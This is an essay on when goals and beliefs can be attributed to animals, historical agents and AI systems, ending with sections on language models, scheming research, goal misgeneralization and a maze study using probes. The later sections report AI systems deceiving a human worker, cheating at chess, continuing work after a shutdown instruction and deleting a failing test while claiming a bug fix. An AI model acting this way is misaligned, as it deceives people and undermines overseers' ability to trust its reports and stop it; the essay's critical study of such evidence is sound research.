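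### The dog at the wrong tree

In "Thoughtless Brutes" (1972), the philosopher Norman Malcolm describes a dog chasing the neighbour's cat. The cat runs towards an oak, then swerves and climbs a nearby maple. The dog doesn't see the swerve, runs on to the oak, rears up against the trunk and barks into the branches. Anyone watching would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, and Malcolm believes they would almost certainly be right.

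Davidson, in *Rational Animals* (1982), asks whether a dog that seems to think a cat has gone up an oak also thinks the cat has gone up the oldest tree in sight, if the oak happens to be that tree. For a person, this question would have an answer. A visitor at the window might believe that the cat is up the oak without knowing which tree is oldest. It would then be true to say she believes the cat is up the oak, but false to say she believes it is up the oldest tree, though both reports are about the same tree. Davidson takes this sensitivity to wording as a mark of belief, desire and intention, but nothing the dog does seems to make one wording right and the other wrong.

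He then offers two arguments. One is that beliefs come only in large webs:

1. The dog can believe that the cat is up the oak only if it has some way of thinking of the tree.
2. To think of something as a tree, it needs many other beliefs about trees, most of them true, such as that they grow, need soil and water, have leaves or needles, and burn.
3. Only a creature with language behaves in complex enough ways to have so many beliefs.
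4. The dog has no language, so it has no beliefs about trees. The same reasoning applies to cats, and to what it wants or fears as well as what it believes.

Davidson admits that this falls short of a proof. At most, he thinks, it suggests that there can hardly be thought without language. His main argument is about surprise:

1. Without beliefs, a creature can't have desires or intentions.
2. A creature with beliefs must be capable of surprise.
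3. To be surprised, it must realise that something it believed was false, so it needs the concept of belief.
4. Only a creature with language can have the concept of belief.
5. The dog therefore has no beliefs, desires or intentions.

Davidson's example for the third step is a man who believes he has a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds no coin. Losing the belief wouldn't be enough to surprise him. He also has to notice the difference between what he thought and what was true. For the fourth step, Davidson has only an analogy. Someone who can't move from one spot can tell the direction of a distant object but needs a second position to work out how far away it is. Similarly, Davidson thinks a creature gets the idea of a world independent of its own beliefs only by comparing what it believes with what someone else tells it. He says he doesn't know how to prove this.

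We predict dogs very well by attributing beliefs and desires to them, but Davidson argues that a useful explanation can have more structure than the behaviour supports. An observer who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might have no better way to explain one than to say that it wanted to destroy the plane. She would be justified in saying so, but wrong. Davidson holds this view while conceding that animals behave much more like people than missiles do, and that we often have no better explanation of what animals do.

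### Stich on Fido's bone

Stich (1979) begins *Do Animals Have Beliefs?* by saying it is very plausible that beliefs and desires explain what higher animals do, for the same reasons that they explain what people do. A man who saw his wife put beer in the fridge goes there when he is thirsty, and a dog that saw where its dinner was put goes there when it is hungry. Since people and higher animals are closely related, it would be odd if the explanation worked for one and not the other.

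Stich finds that he can't state exactly what a dog believes. Fido watches his master bury a meaty bone in the yard, then goes out and digs at the spot. We say that Fido believes there is a meaty bone there and wants to get it. But Fido doesn't know where bones come from or what they do in a body. He would ignore the tiny bones of the middle ear and happily chew a plastic bone coated in flavoured soya. If a person were this ignorant about bones and couldn't be taught, we would not say that he had beliefs about them.

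Stich argues that more research would not let us put Fido's beliefs into words. Psychologists might find out exactly which shapes, textures and chemicals set off Fido's interest, and then list the properties of everything he treats as a bone. But Fido doesn't believe that an object with those geometric and biochemical properties is in front of him, because he knows no geometry or chemistry. Stich concludes that we can put an agent's beliefs into words only if most of its other beliefs on the same topic match ours. Davidson's slightly different condition is that most of the agent's beliefs be true.

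Stich thinks the ordinary idea of belief doesn't settle whether dogs have beliefs, although Starzak and Newen's *How to ascribe beliefs to animals* lists him among those who deny that animals have them. The ordinary idea, he thinks, combines a role in producing behaviour with a content we can put into words, and dogs have states with the first but not the second. He doesn't think a belief must have content we can state, because a scientist of the distant future, explaining a theory unlike anything we know, would surely be expressing beliefs even if no sentence of ours could capture them.

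If a goal had no content, nothing would count as achieving it. Anyone who accepts Stich's argument but still wants to attribute a goal to Fido needs another way to say what would satisfy Fido.

### Aiming at the thing itself

The philosopher David Armstrong holds that a report of the dog's belief doesn't have to capture how the dog thinks. On his account, it means only that the dog believes, of the tree we call the oak, that the cat went up it. We can replace "the oak" with "the oldest tree in sight" and the report will still be true, because we use the words to identify the tree, not to describe how the dog thinks of it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds*, Armstrong thinks that this is how people ordinarily talk about animals. We could read a report of the dog's goal in the same way, as meaning only that there is a certain cat and the dog is trying to catch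 it.

Davidson replies that the dog must still pick out the tree somehow, which again requires the web of beliefs. He is right that the dog must pick out the tree, but it can do so without thinking of it as a tree. It can keep the oak in view, run to it and come back to it later, and this behavior is evidence of which object it has in mind. Similarly, a woman lost in fog can head for a dark shape without knowing whether it is a barn or a boulder. Davidson could say that she at least thinks of it as a solid thing in a landscape. That seems fair, but it suggests that a few basic beliefs might be enough, and he never says how many are needed.

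The second step of Davidson's argument faces a more general objection. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore point out that no two people have all the same background beliefs. If a belief's subject depended on all of them, no two people could ever have beliefs about the same thing. Davidson avoids this by requiring only most of the relevant beliefs. But then a dog might know enough to have beliefs about trees if it knows them as solid things that cats can climb and dogs can't.

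Roskies (2015), in *Davidson on Believers*, questions the third step. Davidson would still attribute beliefs to a person who happened to say nothing all day, working them out from what she did, and animals provide plenty of that sort of evidence. Roskies finds no independent argument in Davidson's work for treating speech as the only behaviour that counts as evidence of belief.

Stich objects that Armstrong's reply works for particular things but not for kinds. Suppose the people who will sit in on Jones's class are exactly the people who have seen a giant panda born in captivity. If Jones believes that the head of department will sit in, it doesn't follow that he believes the head of department has seen a panda born. Armstrong needs a way of reporting beliefs that lets us replace one description with another that applies to the same things, and English has none. Stich grants that we could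 invent one. His deeper complaint is that Armstrong still expects researchers to find the exact content of the dog's belief one day, while Stich thinks no sentence of ours could express it.

The problem with kinds is worse for goals than for beliefs, since an agent often wants something of a certain kind without wanting a particular one. A dog begging in the kitchen wants a bone. If the bones happen to be the only things on the top shelf, it doesn't follow that the dog wants whatever is on the top shelf. It would take a bone from the floor, and it would lose interest in the shelf if someone replaced the bones with tins.

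### What would end the digging

José Luis Bermúdez, in *Thinking without Words* (2003), proposes that we identify what an animal wants by what would end its behaviour. If Fido digs past stones and roots, and stops when he reaches either a real bone or the plastic one with the soya coating, then either would satisfy him. We can use the list of properties that Stich thought useless to describe what would satisfy Fido in our words, without implying that Fido thinks in those words. Bermúdez therefore rejects Stich's claim that we can't give content to the states of an animal whose beliefs are unlike ours, and Davidson's claim that we would first need to find a web of beliefs about bones.

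Bertrand Russell had a similar idea in the 1920s, and Ludwig Wittgenstein mocked it. If I want an apple and somebody punches me in the stomach, taking away my appetite, then on Russell's view, Wittgenstein objected, the punch was what I wanted. Later defenders, such as J. T. Whyte, answer that satisfying a desire also encourages the agent to do the same thing again. Fido will return to a spot where he found a bone, but nobody who has lost his appetite to a punch looks for another one. This answers the objection, but an observer must still separate the bone from what usually comes with it, such as its taste, by changing the situation, as she did for the dog that might have been following a smell.

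Other philosophers deny that content must be structured like a sentence. *Thoughts Animals Can Think* uses Robert Stalnaker's theory, on which the content of a belief is the set of possible situations in which it would be true. It finds animal belief much more plausible on this theory than on one that builds content from word-like parts. The content of a desire could likewise be the set of situations that would satisfy it. We would then not need to ask which of Fido's concepts corresponds to "bone".

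Jacob Beck, in "Why We Can't Say What Animals Think" (2013), accepts that our sentences don't capture some animal thoughts, but explains this without denying that the thoughts are real. Many animals represent quantities roughly, and how well they can compare two quantities depends on the ratio between them. A pigeon may be able to tell 20 pecks from 40 but not 40 from 41. "Forty" is too precise a description of its state, and "about forty" is too vague. Beck thinks the state has a definite content but, like a photograph, a different format from language. On this view, our inability to state a thought doesn't show that it has no content. The explanation applies best to quantities such as number, distance and duration, but it is less obvious that a dog's idea of a bone works like this.

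### Reasons that hold in only one setting

Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, argues that an agent can act for reasons of its own without having concepts. She agrees with Davidson that perceptions and intentions must combine flexibly, so that an animal can try one means to an end, fail and try another. But this flexibility may be limited to one setting. A monkey that sees A dominate B, and B dominate C, might work out that A dominates C and act sensibly on this. The same monkey might be unable to make the equivalent inference about which of three trees has the most fruit. Hurley would say that the monkey has reasons for what it does among other monkeys, on what she calls an "island of practical rationality", even though it has no general concept of "more than".

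Her best-known example is Sheba, a chimpanzee that Sarah Boysen had taught to use the numerals 1 to 4. Boysen offered Sheba two dishes with different numbers of sweets. The dish Sheba pointed to went to another chimpanzee, and Sheba got the remaining dish. She kept pointing to the larger pile and so got fewer sweets. When Boysen replaced the sweets with numerals, Sheba immediately began to choose the smaller number, which got her more sweets. When Boysen switched back to sweets, Sheba went back to choosing the larger pile.

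Sheba may always have known what to do but been unable to stop herself reaching for the sweets. Three-year-olds have similar trouble when they have to point to an empty box to get the chocolate in another. Hurley offers some evidence against this explanation from trials in which one dish held sweets and the other a numeral. A chimpanzee that couldn't resist sweets should have done especially badly, but three chimpanzees did as well as they had with two numerals. The other two performed at chance, one always choosing the sweets and the other always choosing the numeral. The results are too mixed to settle the matter, and Hurley says that her argument needs only the possibility.

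If Hurley is right, the second step of Davidson's web argument requires too much. An animal might aim at getting more sweets with only a patchy grasp of "more". Starzak and Newen seem to take a similar line. The first of their four criteria for animal belief is flexible use of information about the world (Ruhr-Universität Bochum, *What it means when animals have beliefs*, 2020). Hurley acknowledges that some people would say Sheba has a rudimentary concept, and that the choice of word matters little. So whether an agent can aim at something it has no concept of depends partly on how general an ability has to be before we call it a concept.

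### Must a believer be able to be surprised?

Malcolm would reject the third step of the surprise argument. He distinguishes thinking that the cat is up the tree from having the thought that it is, and says only the second requires awareness of one's own thinking. The dog at the oak can therefore be wrong without being able to reflect on its mistake.

Donald Weiss tried to describe a creature that could reflect without language. His example, Arthur, is a sort of super-dog from another planet who has always lived alone. Arthur finds a strange metal, heats it and tries to hammer it into shape, but it won't bend. He paces, sits still for fifteen minutes, then leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Davidson agrees that Arthur has beliefs if he is surprised, and objects only that Weiss assumes the surprise in how he describes the scene. That is a reasonable complaint about the story,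 but it leaves open whether an animal could behave in a way that we could explain only by saying it was surprised.

Roskies asks what Davidson means by "the concept of belief". If he means what psychologists usually test, an understanding that somebody can believe something false, then the argument wrongly implies that a two-year-old who asks for juice doesn't really want any, because she is too young to have an explicit concept of belief. If he means only a sense that the world may not be as one took it to be, it is hard to see why this requires language. Roskies concludes that at least one premise is false on any consistent reading, and that the argument looks sound only when the meaning shifts between premises. Roskies adds that Davidson's picture of two creatures comparing their impressions of an object doesn't seem to require either of them to have the richer concept.

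*Animal Belief (2000)* also finds Davidson's argument inadequate but defends his conclusion. It argues that a believer must be able to tell a change in its beliefs from a change in the world, and that only language makes this possible. But the two-year-old is a problem for this argument as well. Perhaps she could tell the two apart if asked in the right way, but we decide that she wants juice without checking whether she can.

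### The frog and the pellet

The oak and the oldest tree in sight are the same tree, so the dog has reached it when its paws are on that trunk, whichever way the dog thinks of it. A frog that snaps at flies is a harder case. In "What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain" (1959), Jerome Lettvin and three colleagues reported that a frog will leap at any small object that moves like an insect, but will starve when surrounded by food that doesn't move. A frog will also snap at a lead pellet flicked past it. Snapping at the pellet is a mistake if the frog wants flies or food, but a success if it wants small dark moving things.

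An observer could narrow down the answer by changing the situation:

| Change | If it wants flies | If it wants food | If it wants small dark moving things |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large pale worm crawls past | Ignores it | Snaps | Ignores it |
| The frog has a full stomach | Keeps snapping | Stops | Keeps snapping |
| It has already swallowed many pellets | Learns to refuse them | Learns to refuse them | Keeps snapping |
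| A dead fly lies in plain view | Takes it | Takes it | Ignores it |

Frogs eat worms and many other animals, so their goal is probably not flies specifically. They ignore dead animals, which seems to suggest that the goal is small moving things, although a frog that wanted food might just be unable to recognise food that doesn't move. Learning would be the most useful evidence. Toads that have been stung by a bumblebee later refuse bumblebees and even harmless flies that look like them. If a frog learned in the same way to refuse pellets but kept taking flies, its behaviour would give us a reason to say that taking the earlier pellets was a mistake.

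Suppose a frog never learns to stop snapping at pellets, though it snaps only when it is hungry. We could say that it wants food and takes anything small, dark and moving to be food, or that it wants small, dark, moving things whenever it is hungry. Both descriptions predict the same snaps in every situation, so no test of its behaviour can decide between them.

Some philosophers appeal instead to the frog's evolutionary history. Ruth Millikan argues that snapping spread among frogs because it brought their ancestors food, so its purpose is to get food, and snapping at the pellet is a mistake. Fodor replied that nearly all the small, dark, moving things those ancestors encountered were food, so the same history supports either description. Karen Neander, who also relies on evolution, thinks the frog's visual state represents something small, dark and moving, because that is what its visual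 system evolved to respond to.

Hurley raises the same question about the thermostat. Nothing in its workings determines whether it is failing to reach one target or succeeding in reaching another. She thinks a more complex system with an evolutionary history can make real mistakes, though she admits she has no conclusive argument for this. A frog has such a history, but a frog that never learns from pellets has little flexibility. It seems best to say that the frog is after food or small moving prey, and that there may be no more exact answer.

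Philosophers sometimes ask whether a frog wants a fly or a collection of connected fly parts. No test settles this, but the frog has to catch the same thing in either case.

### Intended under one description

Lucina intentionally hailed a taxi, but she didn't intentionally stir the air. We can find such differences in people by asking them "Why?", as Anscombe does in *Intention* (1957). In her example, a man is sawing a plank that belongs to Smith. If we ask why he is sawing Smith's plank and he replies that he didn't know it was Smith's, then "sawing Smith's plank" doesn't describe his goal.

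In *Problems in the Explanation of Action*, Davidson argues that a new description of an action explains it only if it gives the purpose the agent had. He imagines raising his paralysed left arm by pulling a rope with his right. If he thought the rope was tied to a bag of groceries, he would still be raising his arm by pulling it, but describing the action as raising his arm wouldn't explain why he pulled.

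Philosophers have often read Anscombe as separating human intention from anything in animals, because a man using a saw can answer the question "Why?" and a dog can't. She denies that a cat stalking a bird is expressing an intention, since it has no way to express one. But in the same book she says that we do ascribe intentions to animals, and she describes the cat as stalking the bird *in* crouching and slinking along with its eye on it. In a later paper, "Under a Description" (1979), she considers a bird that lands on a twig to peck at some seed and gets its feet stuck in birdlime. The bird landed to get the seed, not to get stuck, and it doesn't need the descriptions that an observer uses to draw this distinction.

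This is right about the seed and the birdlime, because either can be present without the other. The bird would land on a clean twig with seed on it but would have no reason to land on a sticky twig without seed. It is less helpful with "oak" and "oldest tree in sight". A forester could intend to fell an oak without wanting to fell the oldest tree, and he might put down his saw if he learned that they were the same tree. Nothing similar would happen with the dog, so the finer distinction gives us no reason to attribute one goal to it instead of the other.

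### Skinner's rule and later concepts

In "Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas" (1969), the historian Quentin Skinner argues that nobody can have meant or done something that he "could never be brought to accept as a correct description" of what he had meant or done. Skinner was criticizing historians who found modern ideas in old books. Some, for instance, had credited the fourteenth-century writer Marsilius of Padua with the doctrine of the separation of powers because of some remarks he made about rulers and the people. The doctrine grew out of later arguments about why the Roman Republic fell, which Marsilius could not have known.

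Skinner allows that a later description can be true of an act without giving its aim. Petrarch may have opened the Renaissance when he climbed Mont Ventoux in 1336, but he can't have climbed it in order to do that. Davidson makes a similar point about his great-great-grandfather, whom nobody could have described as Davidson's great-great-grandfather during his lifetime. A later observer has more true descriptions to choose from, but most of them don't help in finding out what anyone wanted.

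Ian Hacking adds that people can intend some acts only once a description of them exists. In "Making Up People" (1986), he says that a feudal serf could put food on a table but could not choose to be a Parisian café waiter, because there was no such thing to be. To take a simpler example, a toddler who pushes a king and a rook onto the right squares has not tried to castle, and no experiment could show that she had. Castling depends on the rules of chess, and she can't aim at it without some idea of them.

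Skinner's rule is less convincing when the outcome doesn't depend on a description. In the English open-field system, a villager often farmed many small strips scattered around the village instead of one block of land. This wasted time and reduced the harvest. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey (1976) argued that the villagers accepted these losses because scattered strips reduced the risk of disaster. Hail might flatten one field and miss another, and clay and sandy soils suffer in different kinds of weather. An economist would call this diversification and measure it by the variance of the harvest, a concept no medieval villager had.

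Taken literally, Skinner's rule doesn't clearly settle whether the villagers aimed to reduce their risk, because the answer depends on what "could never be brought to accept" means. After an hour's explanation, a villager might well have accepted the economist's description as a more exact way of saying that he didn't want to lose everything in one storm. On that looser reading, the rule allows McCloskey's explanation. But Skinner also rules out explanations that depend on classifications that were not available to the agent. This stricter version excludes McCloskey's explanation, because the concept of variance was certainly not available to the villagers.

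The looser version seems better here. The later concept explains why people would put up with a smaller harvest for generations, which "he did it because his father did" does not. It also lets us predict that villagers with other protection against a bad year, such as good grain stores or relatives in another valley, would have been readier to exchange strips and farm a single block. If they were, we would have evidence that they cared about the risk, even if no record showed anyone mentioning it.

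If the villagers kept their strips regardless, that would be evidence against McCloskey's explanation. Some historians have proposed that the strips came from dividing land among heirs. If that were the only reason for them, lower risk would have been a useful side effect, and McCloskey's account would describe how the system benefited the villagers, not what any of them was trying to do.

Even if the evidence favours McCloskey, we should state the goal carefully. "He wanted to minimise the variance of his harvest" attributes to the villager a calculation he could not have made. It also implies that he would find a bumper crop as unwelcome as a failed one, since both increase the variance, but farmers welcome bumper crops. "He wanted to avoid losing everything in one year" fits his behaviour better, and he could have understood it.

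## Can goals be attributed to AI systems in this way?

Whatever the medieval villager was trying to do with his scattered strips, the goal was clearly his. With a chatbot such as ChatGPT, it is unclear even who or what would have the goal. Chatbots run on language models, AI systems trained to continue text. Given "The cat sat on the", a language model calculates how probable each possible next word is. A program picks one of the likelier words, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Companies usually train the model further to act as a helpful assistant, and many now give it tools, such as a code editor and a web browser, so that it can carry out long tasks as an "agent". People who watch it work say it is trying to fix a bug, much as they say a dog is trying to get out of the yard.

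### What would the goal belong to?

One candidate for the thing that has the goals is the trained network, the fixed collection of numbers that training produces. But the same network serves many people at once. One person might ask it to play chess as well as it can while another asks it to lose convincingly to a six-year-old. If the network had the goals of both games, it would be trying to win and trying to lose at the same time. People have conflicting desires too, but a man who wants both to win and to let his daughter win has to settle the conflict before he moves. The network has no such conflict to settle, because neither game affects the other.

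Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggest in "Role Play with Large Language Models" (2023) thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays fairly thinks of an object before the questions start. A chatbot may say that it has done so, but if the user asks for the answer and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object each time. Each object fits the chatbot's earlier answers, but it had not settled on any of them. Similarly, a chatbot that begs a user not to switch it off may be continuing the conversation as a robot in a film would, without wanting to survive.

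*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares a language model to an actor. If an actor improvises as a gangster who kneecaps his rivals, we can't infer from this what he wants himself or how he will behave in another play. The comparison is a good reason not to infer a model's aims from one performance, but it is less helpful for understanding what lies behind the performance. An actor still has desires of his own when the play ends, whereas a language model produces nothing until someone gives it a text to continue. Its usual manner as a polite assistant is also learned, so there may be no private desires behind those of the character it plays.

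The goal might instead belong to a single run, such as one conversation or one attempt at a task. David Chalmers defends a view of this kind in "What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models" (2025). In his view, the thread of text that the model keeps extending holds a conversation together. He argues that we are not talking to a particular machine, because a company may process consecutive messages on different computers, and each computer handles many conversations. To avoid assuming that the system has a mind, Chalmers uses the term "quasi-desires", which means that we can interpret the system's behaviour as that of something with desires.

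For most purposes, a single run seems the best thing to attribute a goal to. Within a run, an agent fixing a bug keeps a record of what it has tried, and an observer who sees one fix fail can predict that it will look for another. She can't carry that prediction over to a run with different instructions. If a tendency appears in run after run whatever the instructions, as an eagerness to please might, it makes more sense to attribute it to the network.

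### What would be enough?

People usually ask a question because they want to know something and believe their hearer may know it. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, asks whether language models also converse for reasons or just produce text mechanically, like a parrot or a printer. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has compared language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written but don't want anything themselves.

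Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, set out what an interpretationist would need to disagree with Gopnik. They judge how well beliefs and desires explain a system's behaviour by whether the resulting predictions are accurate, cover many different circumstances, and are easy to work out. "The apple wants to reach the ground" is easy to apply but, like the desires of Dennett's lectern, covers almost no circumstances. "She wants coffee" does much better because it lets us predict that she will go to the café, that she won't want another after several cups, and that she may be back tomorrow.

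Suppose a user tells a language model that Lu is a professor of French history. The model may then write that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. We can predict these answers much more easily by supposing that the model believes Lu is a professor of French history than by tracing them through the training text and the network's weights. That tracing would give a complete explanation, but nobody could use it to predict the next answer. Attributing beliefs works even when the model makes things up. If it claims without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will write that her office is in Cambridge. If it contradicted itself about everything, Lederman and Mahowald would deny that it had any beliefs.

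They also argue from new names. A model was asked for a story that gives a historical figure a new name, and it called Robespierre "Marion Starlight". A photocopied biography can refer to Shakespeare because its author did, and a model's sentences about Shakespeare may likewise get their meaning from the people who wrote its training text. But nobody in the training text had used "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre, so the new name can't have got its meaning that way. On a standard theory, someone who introduces a name has to intend to use it for a particular person. If the name in the story refers to Robespierre, then either the model had such an intention or the theory needs changing.

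One objection is that the reader supplies the reference. Lederman and Mahowald answer with the example of a frog that has evolved to croak before rain, and whose croak happens to sound like "rain". An English speaker could learn from the croak that rain is coming, but it wouldn't be an English word. They claim only that the new names are some evidence of intentions, and accept that a critic could deny that the names refer to anyone. Even if they are right, an intention to call Robespierre by a certain name is very modest, and is no evidence that the model wants anything once the story is finished.

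Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* tests language models against two theories of desire. Interpretationists hold that a model has goals if its outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of them. Representationalists also require the model to have internal states that represent things and play the right part in producing its behaviour.

They think the evidence for internal representations is strong. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on lists of moves in the board game Othello without giving it the rules or a board. They then trained a probe, a small program that predicts some piece of information from a network's internal activity. Using only that activity, the probe classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%.

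The evidence about goals is less clear. Coding agents break a large task into smaller ones, write a plan, run tests and try something else when the plan fails, which looks very much like acting on a desire. But Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the goal comes from the user's instructions, that each session usually starts afresh, and that a slight change of wording can change what a model does. The first of these objections seems to matter least, because Mr Gardner still has the goal of buying wine when he buys it at his wife's request.

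Sensitivity to wording is more serious, since an agent with a goal should pursue it by various means in various circumstances. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. The first is that each session produces a different agent with its own goals, so the agent that plays chess has no goals about poetry. The second is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the different outputs, and that the model sometimes says things it doesn't believe. The second reply could be used to explain any output unless an observer says in advance what a model that wanted to please would do, for example when a user insists on a false answer but would be grateful for a correction.

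Goldstein and Levinstein do not settle the question. They expect representationalists to settle it sooner, because researchers can inspect everything that happens inside a language model. Goldstein and Lederman develop the interpretationist side further in "What Does ChatGPT Want?" (2025). Like Lederman and Mahowald, they hold that a system has a desire if attributing that desire explains its behaviour well enough, and that no particular internal state is necessary.

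### What chimpanzees taught psychologists

Summerfield and colleagues worry about research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that its developers don't want it to have. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". Her trainers took this as evidence of linguistic creativity. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted everything his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was a jumble of repeated requests for an orange. Nim may have learned only that signing a lot brought treats.

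Some evidence of scheming has similar weaknesses. In a well-known story, the language model GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out robots, and pretended to be blind. People who repeat the story rarely mention that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing. Researchers also reported that models often cheated at chess against a strong program. One model tried to rewrite the position in 74% of its games, but the researchers' definition of cheating also included unexpected moves, which may have been bad moves.

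Summerfield and colleagues also ask for better comparisons. Researchers who tell a model to finish a set of problems at all costs, and then tell it to shut down, may conclude that it is trying to survive if it sometimes keeps working. But the two instructions conflict, and the model might waver in the same way if someone told it to recommend one dessert and then mentioned that another was better. If it did, researchers could explain both results without attributing a desire for survival to the model.

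These are objections to weak evidence, and Summerfield and colleagues explicitly say that AI systems might scheme. They suggest that researchers could strengthen the evidence by counting how often the behaviour occurs, testing more ordinary explanations, and using situations that don't push the model towards the result. If the evidence for a goal met these standards, the goal would be much harder to dismiss.

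### When beliefs and drives are both unknown

The example of the man with the umbrella showed why nobody can infer a goal from an action without assuming something about the agent's beliefs. An observer can usually assume quite a lot about an animal's goals. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) note in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses in most situations. With the goal more or less fixed, the observer can work out what the animal believes from what it does.

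Nobody has a comparable list for language models, and their apparent beliefs are less stable than an animal's. If a researcher changes the prompt to find out what a model believes, she may change the belief, or the model may respond to the situation she describes by playing a role. She then has to infer the model's goals and beliefs together, even though testing the beliefs may change them.

Smith and colleagues add that a model in an ordinary conversation only talks. We usually expose liars by their actions. If a man says the ice is safe but walks around the pond, we take his action as better evidence of what he believes. If a chatbot says the ice is safe and later says it isn't, neither statement is better evidence of its belief than the other.

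This makes text-only conversation a poor place to look for goals, but it is a weaker objection to attributing goals to agents with tools. An observer can compare what a coding agent says with what it does, such as when it says it has fixed a bug and then deletes the failing test. The observer also knows what the user asked for, which is a good first guess at the agent's goal. Smith and colleagues recommend studying agents for similar reasons. The difficulty remains for any goals the agent has in addition to its instructions, which are often the ones people most want to know about.

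### Does a language model intend only to predict?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that language models have the intentions that meaning requires. When Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window, whether she means an animal or a piece of sports equipment depends on what she intends. She intends the animal if her idea of the animal, rather than her idea of the equipment, leads her to speak, even if she never thinks about her intention.

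They argue that nothing in a language model plays this part. The model breaks text into short pieces called tokens and gives each a number, and "bat" gets the same number in both senses. During training, the model learns to predict the next token. They conclude that if it intends anything at all, it intends to predict tokens.

The point about "bat" holds only where the text enters the network. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, each layer then adjusts the numbers that stand for a word based on the words before it. By the later layers, the numbers for "bat" can differ between a story about caves and one about cricket.

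Inferring a goal from what training rewards is also risky. Evolution favoured birds that left more descendants, but birds have no concept of descendants. Smith and colleagues make this comparison, and doubt that reducing errors in training would be a goal in any psychological sense. Later training also rewards things other than prediction, such as answers people rate highly.

Researchers have found internal states that look more like intentions to do a particular task. When a prompt contains a few examples of a task, such as pairs of opposites, researchers can extract a "function vector" from the network's activity. This vector represents the task and causes the model to perform it. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, report that the philosopher Williams finds that such states have some, but not all, of the features Bratman requires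 of an intention.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument is mostly about whether AI systems mean anything by the words they produce. A system that means nothing by its words might still steer towards a particular square in a maze.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Some of the clearest evidence about goals in AI systems comes from a simple game. In "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles. The agent earned a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right end of the level during training, and it learned to get there reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in other places, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles skillfully.

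During training, an observer could not have told whether the agent was after the coin or the end of the level, just as she couldn't tell whether the dog wanted its food or the smell. Moving the coin away from the end of the level let her tell the two goals apart. The agent's skill is also part of the evidence. If it had crashed into the first obstacle, the new levels might just have confused it, but it avoided the obstacles and went to the end of the level instead of the coin.

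The result fits more than one description of the agent's goal. The agent may have been trying to reach the end of the level, or it may have learned only to keep moving right. The researchers could distinguish these by building a level that ended on the left. But they had already shown that an agent's goal can differ from the one its designers rewarded. The reward function is therefore evidence about the agent's goal, but it doesn't settle what the goal is.

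Langosco and colleagues found a similar result with an agent trained to open chests in mazes. Opening chests required keys, which were scarce during training. When they tested the agent in mazes with plenty of keys, it collected more than it could use. Collecting every key had been a good way to open chests in training, so the agent had not learned to stop when extra keys were useless.

### A language model in a maze

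Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, put a language model in a maze and examined both its moves and its internal activity. They used GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model that outsiders can run and inspect. The model saw the whole maze as text, including its own position and the goal square, and at each step chose to go up, down, left or right. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open floors to dense mazes. The researchers made ten grids for each combination of size and wall density and ran the model ten times on each grid. They stopped any run that took more than 1.5 times as many steps as the shortest route.

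The model made more mistakes in larger mazes and in mazes with more walls. But it did about equally well when the researchers reflected or rotated a maze, or swapped its starting point with the goal. This counts against the simplest explanation of its success, that it had learned to head in a particular direction, as the CoinRun agent may have done.

They then tested whether the model could deal with means and ends. In some mazes, the model had to fetch a key to get through a locked door, and it succeeded every time. When they removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them. Of the moves that were not on a shortest route, 75% took it towards the key. About half of all steps on a grid bring an agent closer to any given square, so this figure is less striking than it sounds.

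In a further test, the model had two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it. It picked up the key in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal in 71.4%. It reached the goal in 75.5% of runs in the same maze without a key, so the key may have been a slight distraction.

Did the model want the key? Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competed with the instruction to reach the goal. It might also have believed, wrongly, that it would need the key later. An observer could investigate by telling the model that it would lose points for every key it picked up. If it then left keys alone, its earlier detours probably depended on what it expected a key to do, as the lightly trained rats' lever pressing depended on the sugar. If it kept making detours, it either wanted keys for their own sake or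 was responding to them out of habit.

### What the probes added

Arghal and colleagues trained probes to recover a map of the maze from the model's internal activity just before it began to reason about its next move. The probes classified each square as containing the model, the goal, a wall or nothing. The better kind of probe classified about 70% of squares correctly. Its map of the walls was imprecise, but its predicted positions for the model and the goal were off by less than two squares on average, even in the largest mazes.

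The researchers used the recovered maps to examine the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right on the map the probe recovered. This suggests that the model often went the wrong way because it had the wrong location for itself or the goal. From the moves alone, it would have been hard to tell such a model from one that was only weakly pursuing the goal.

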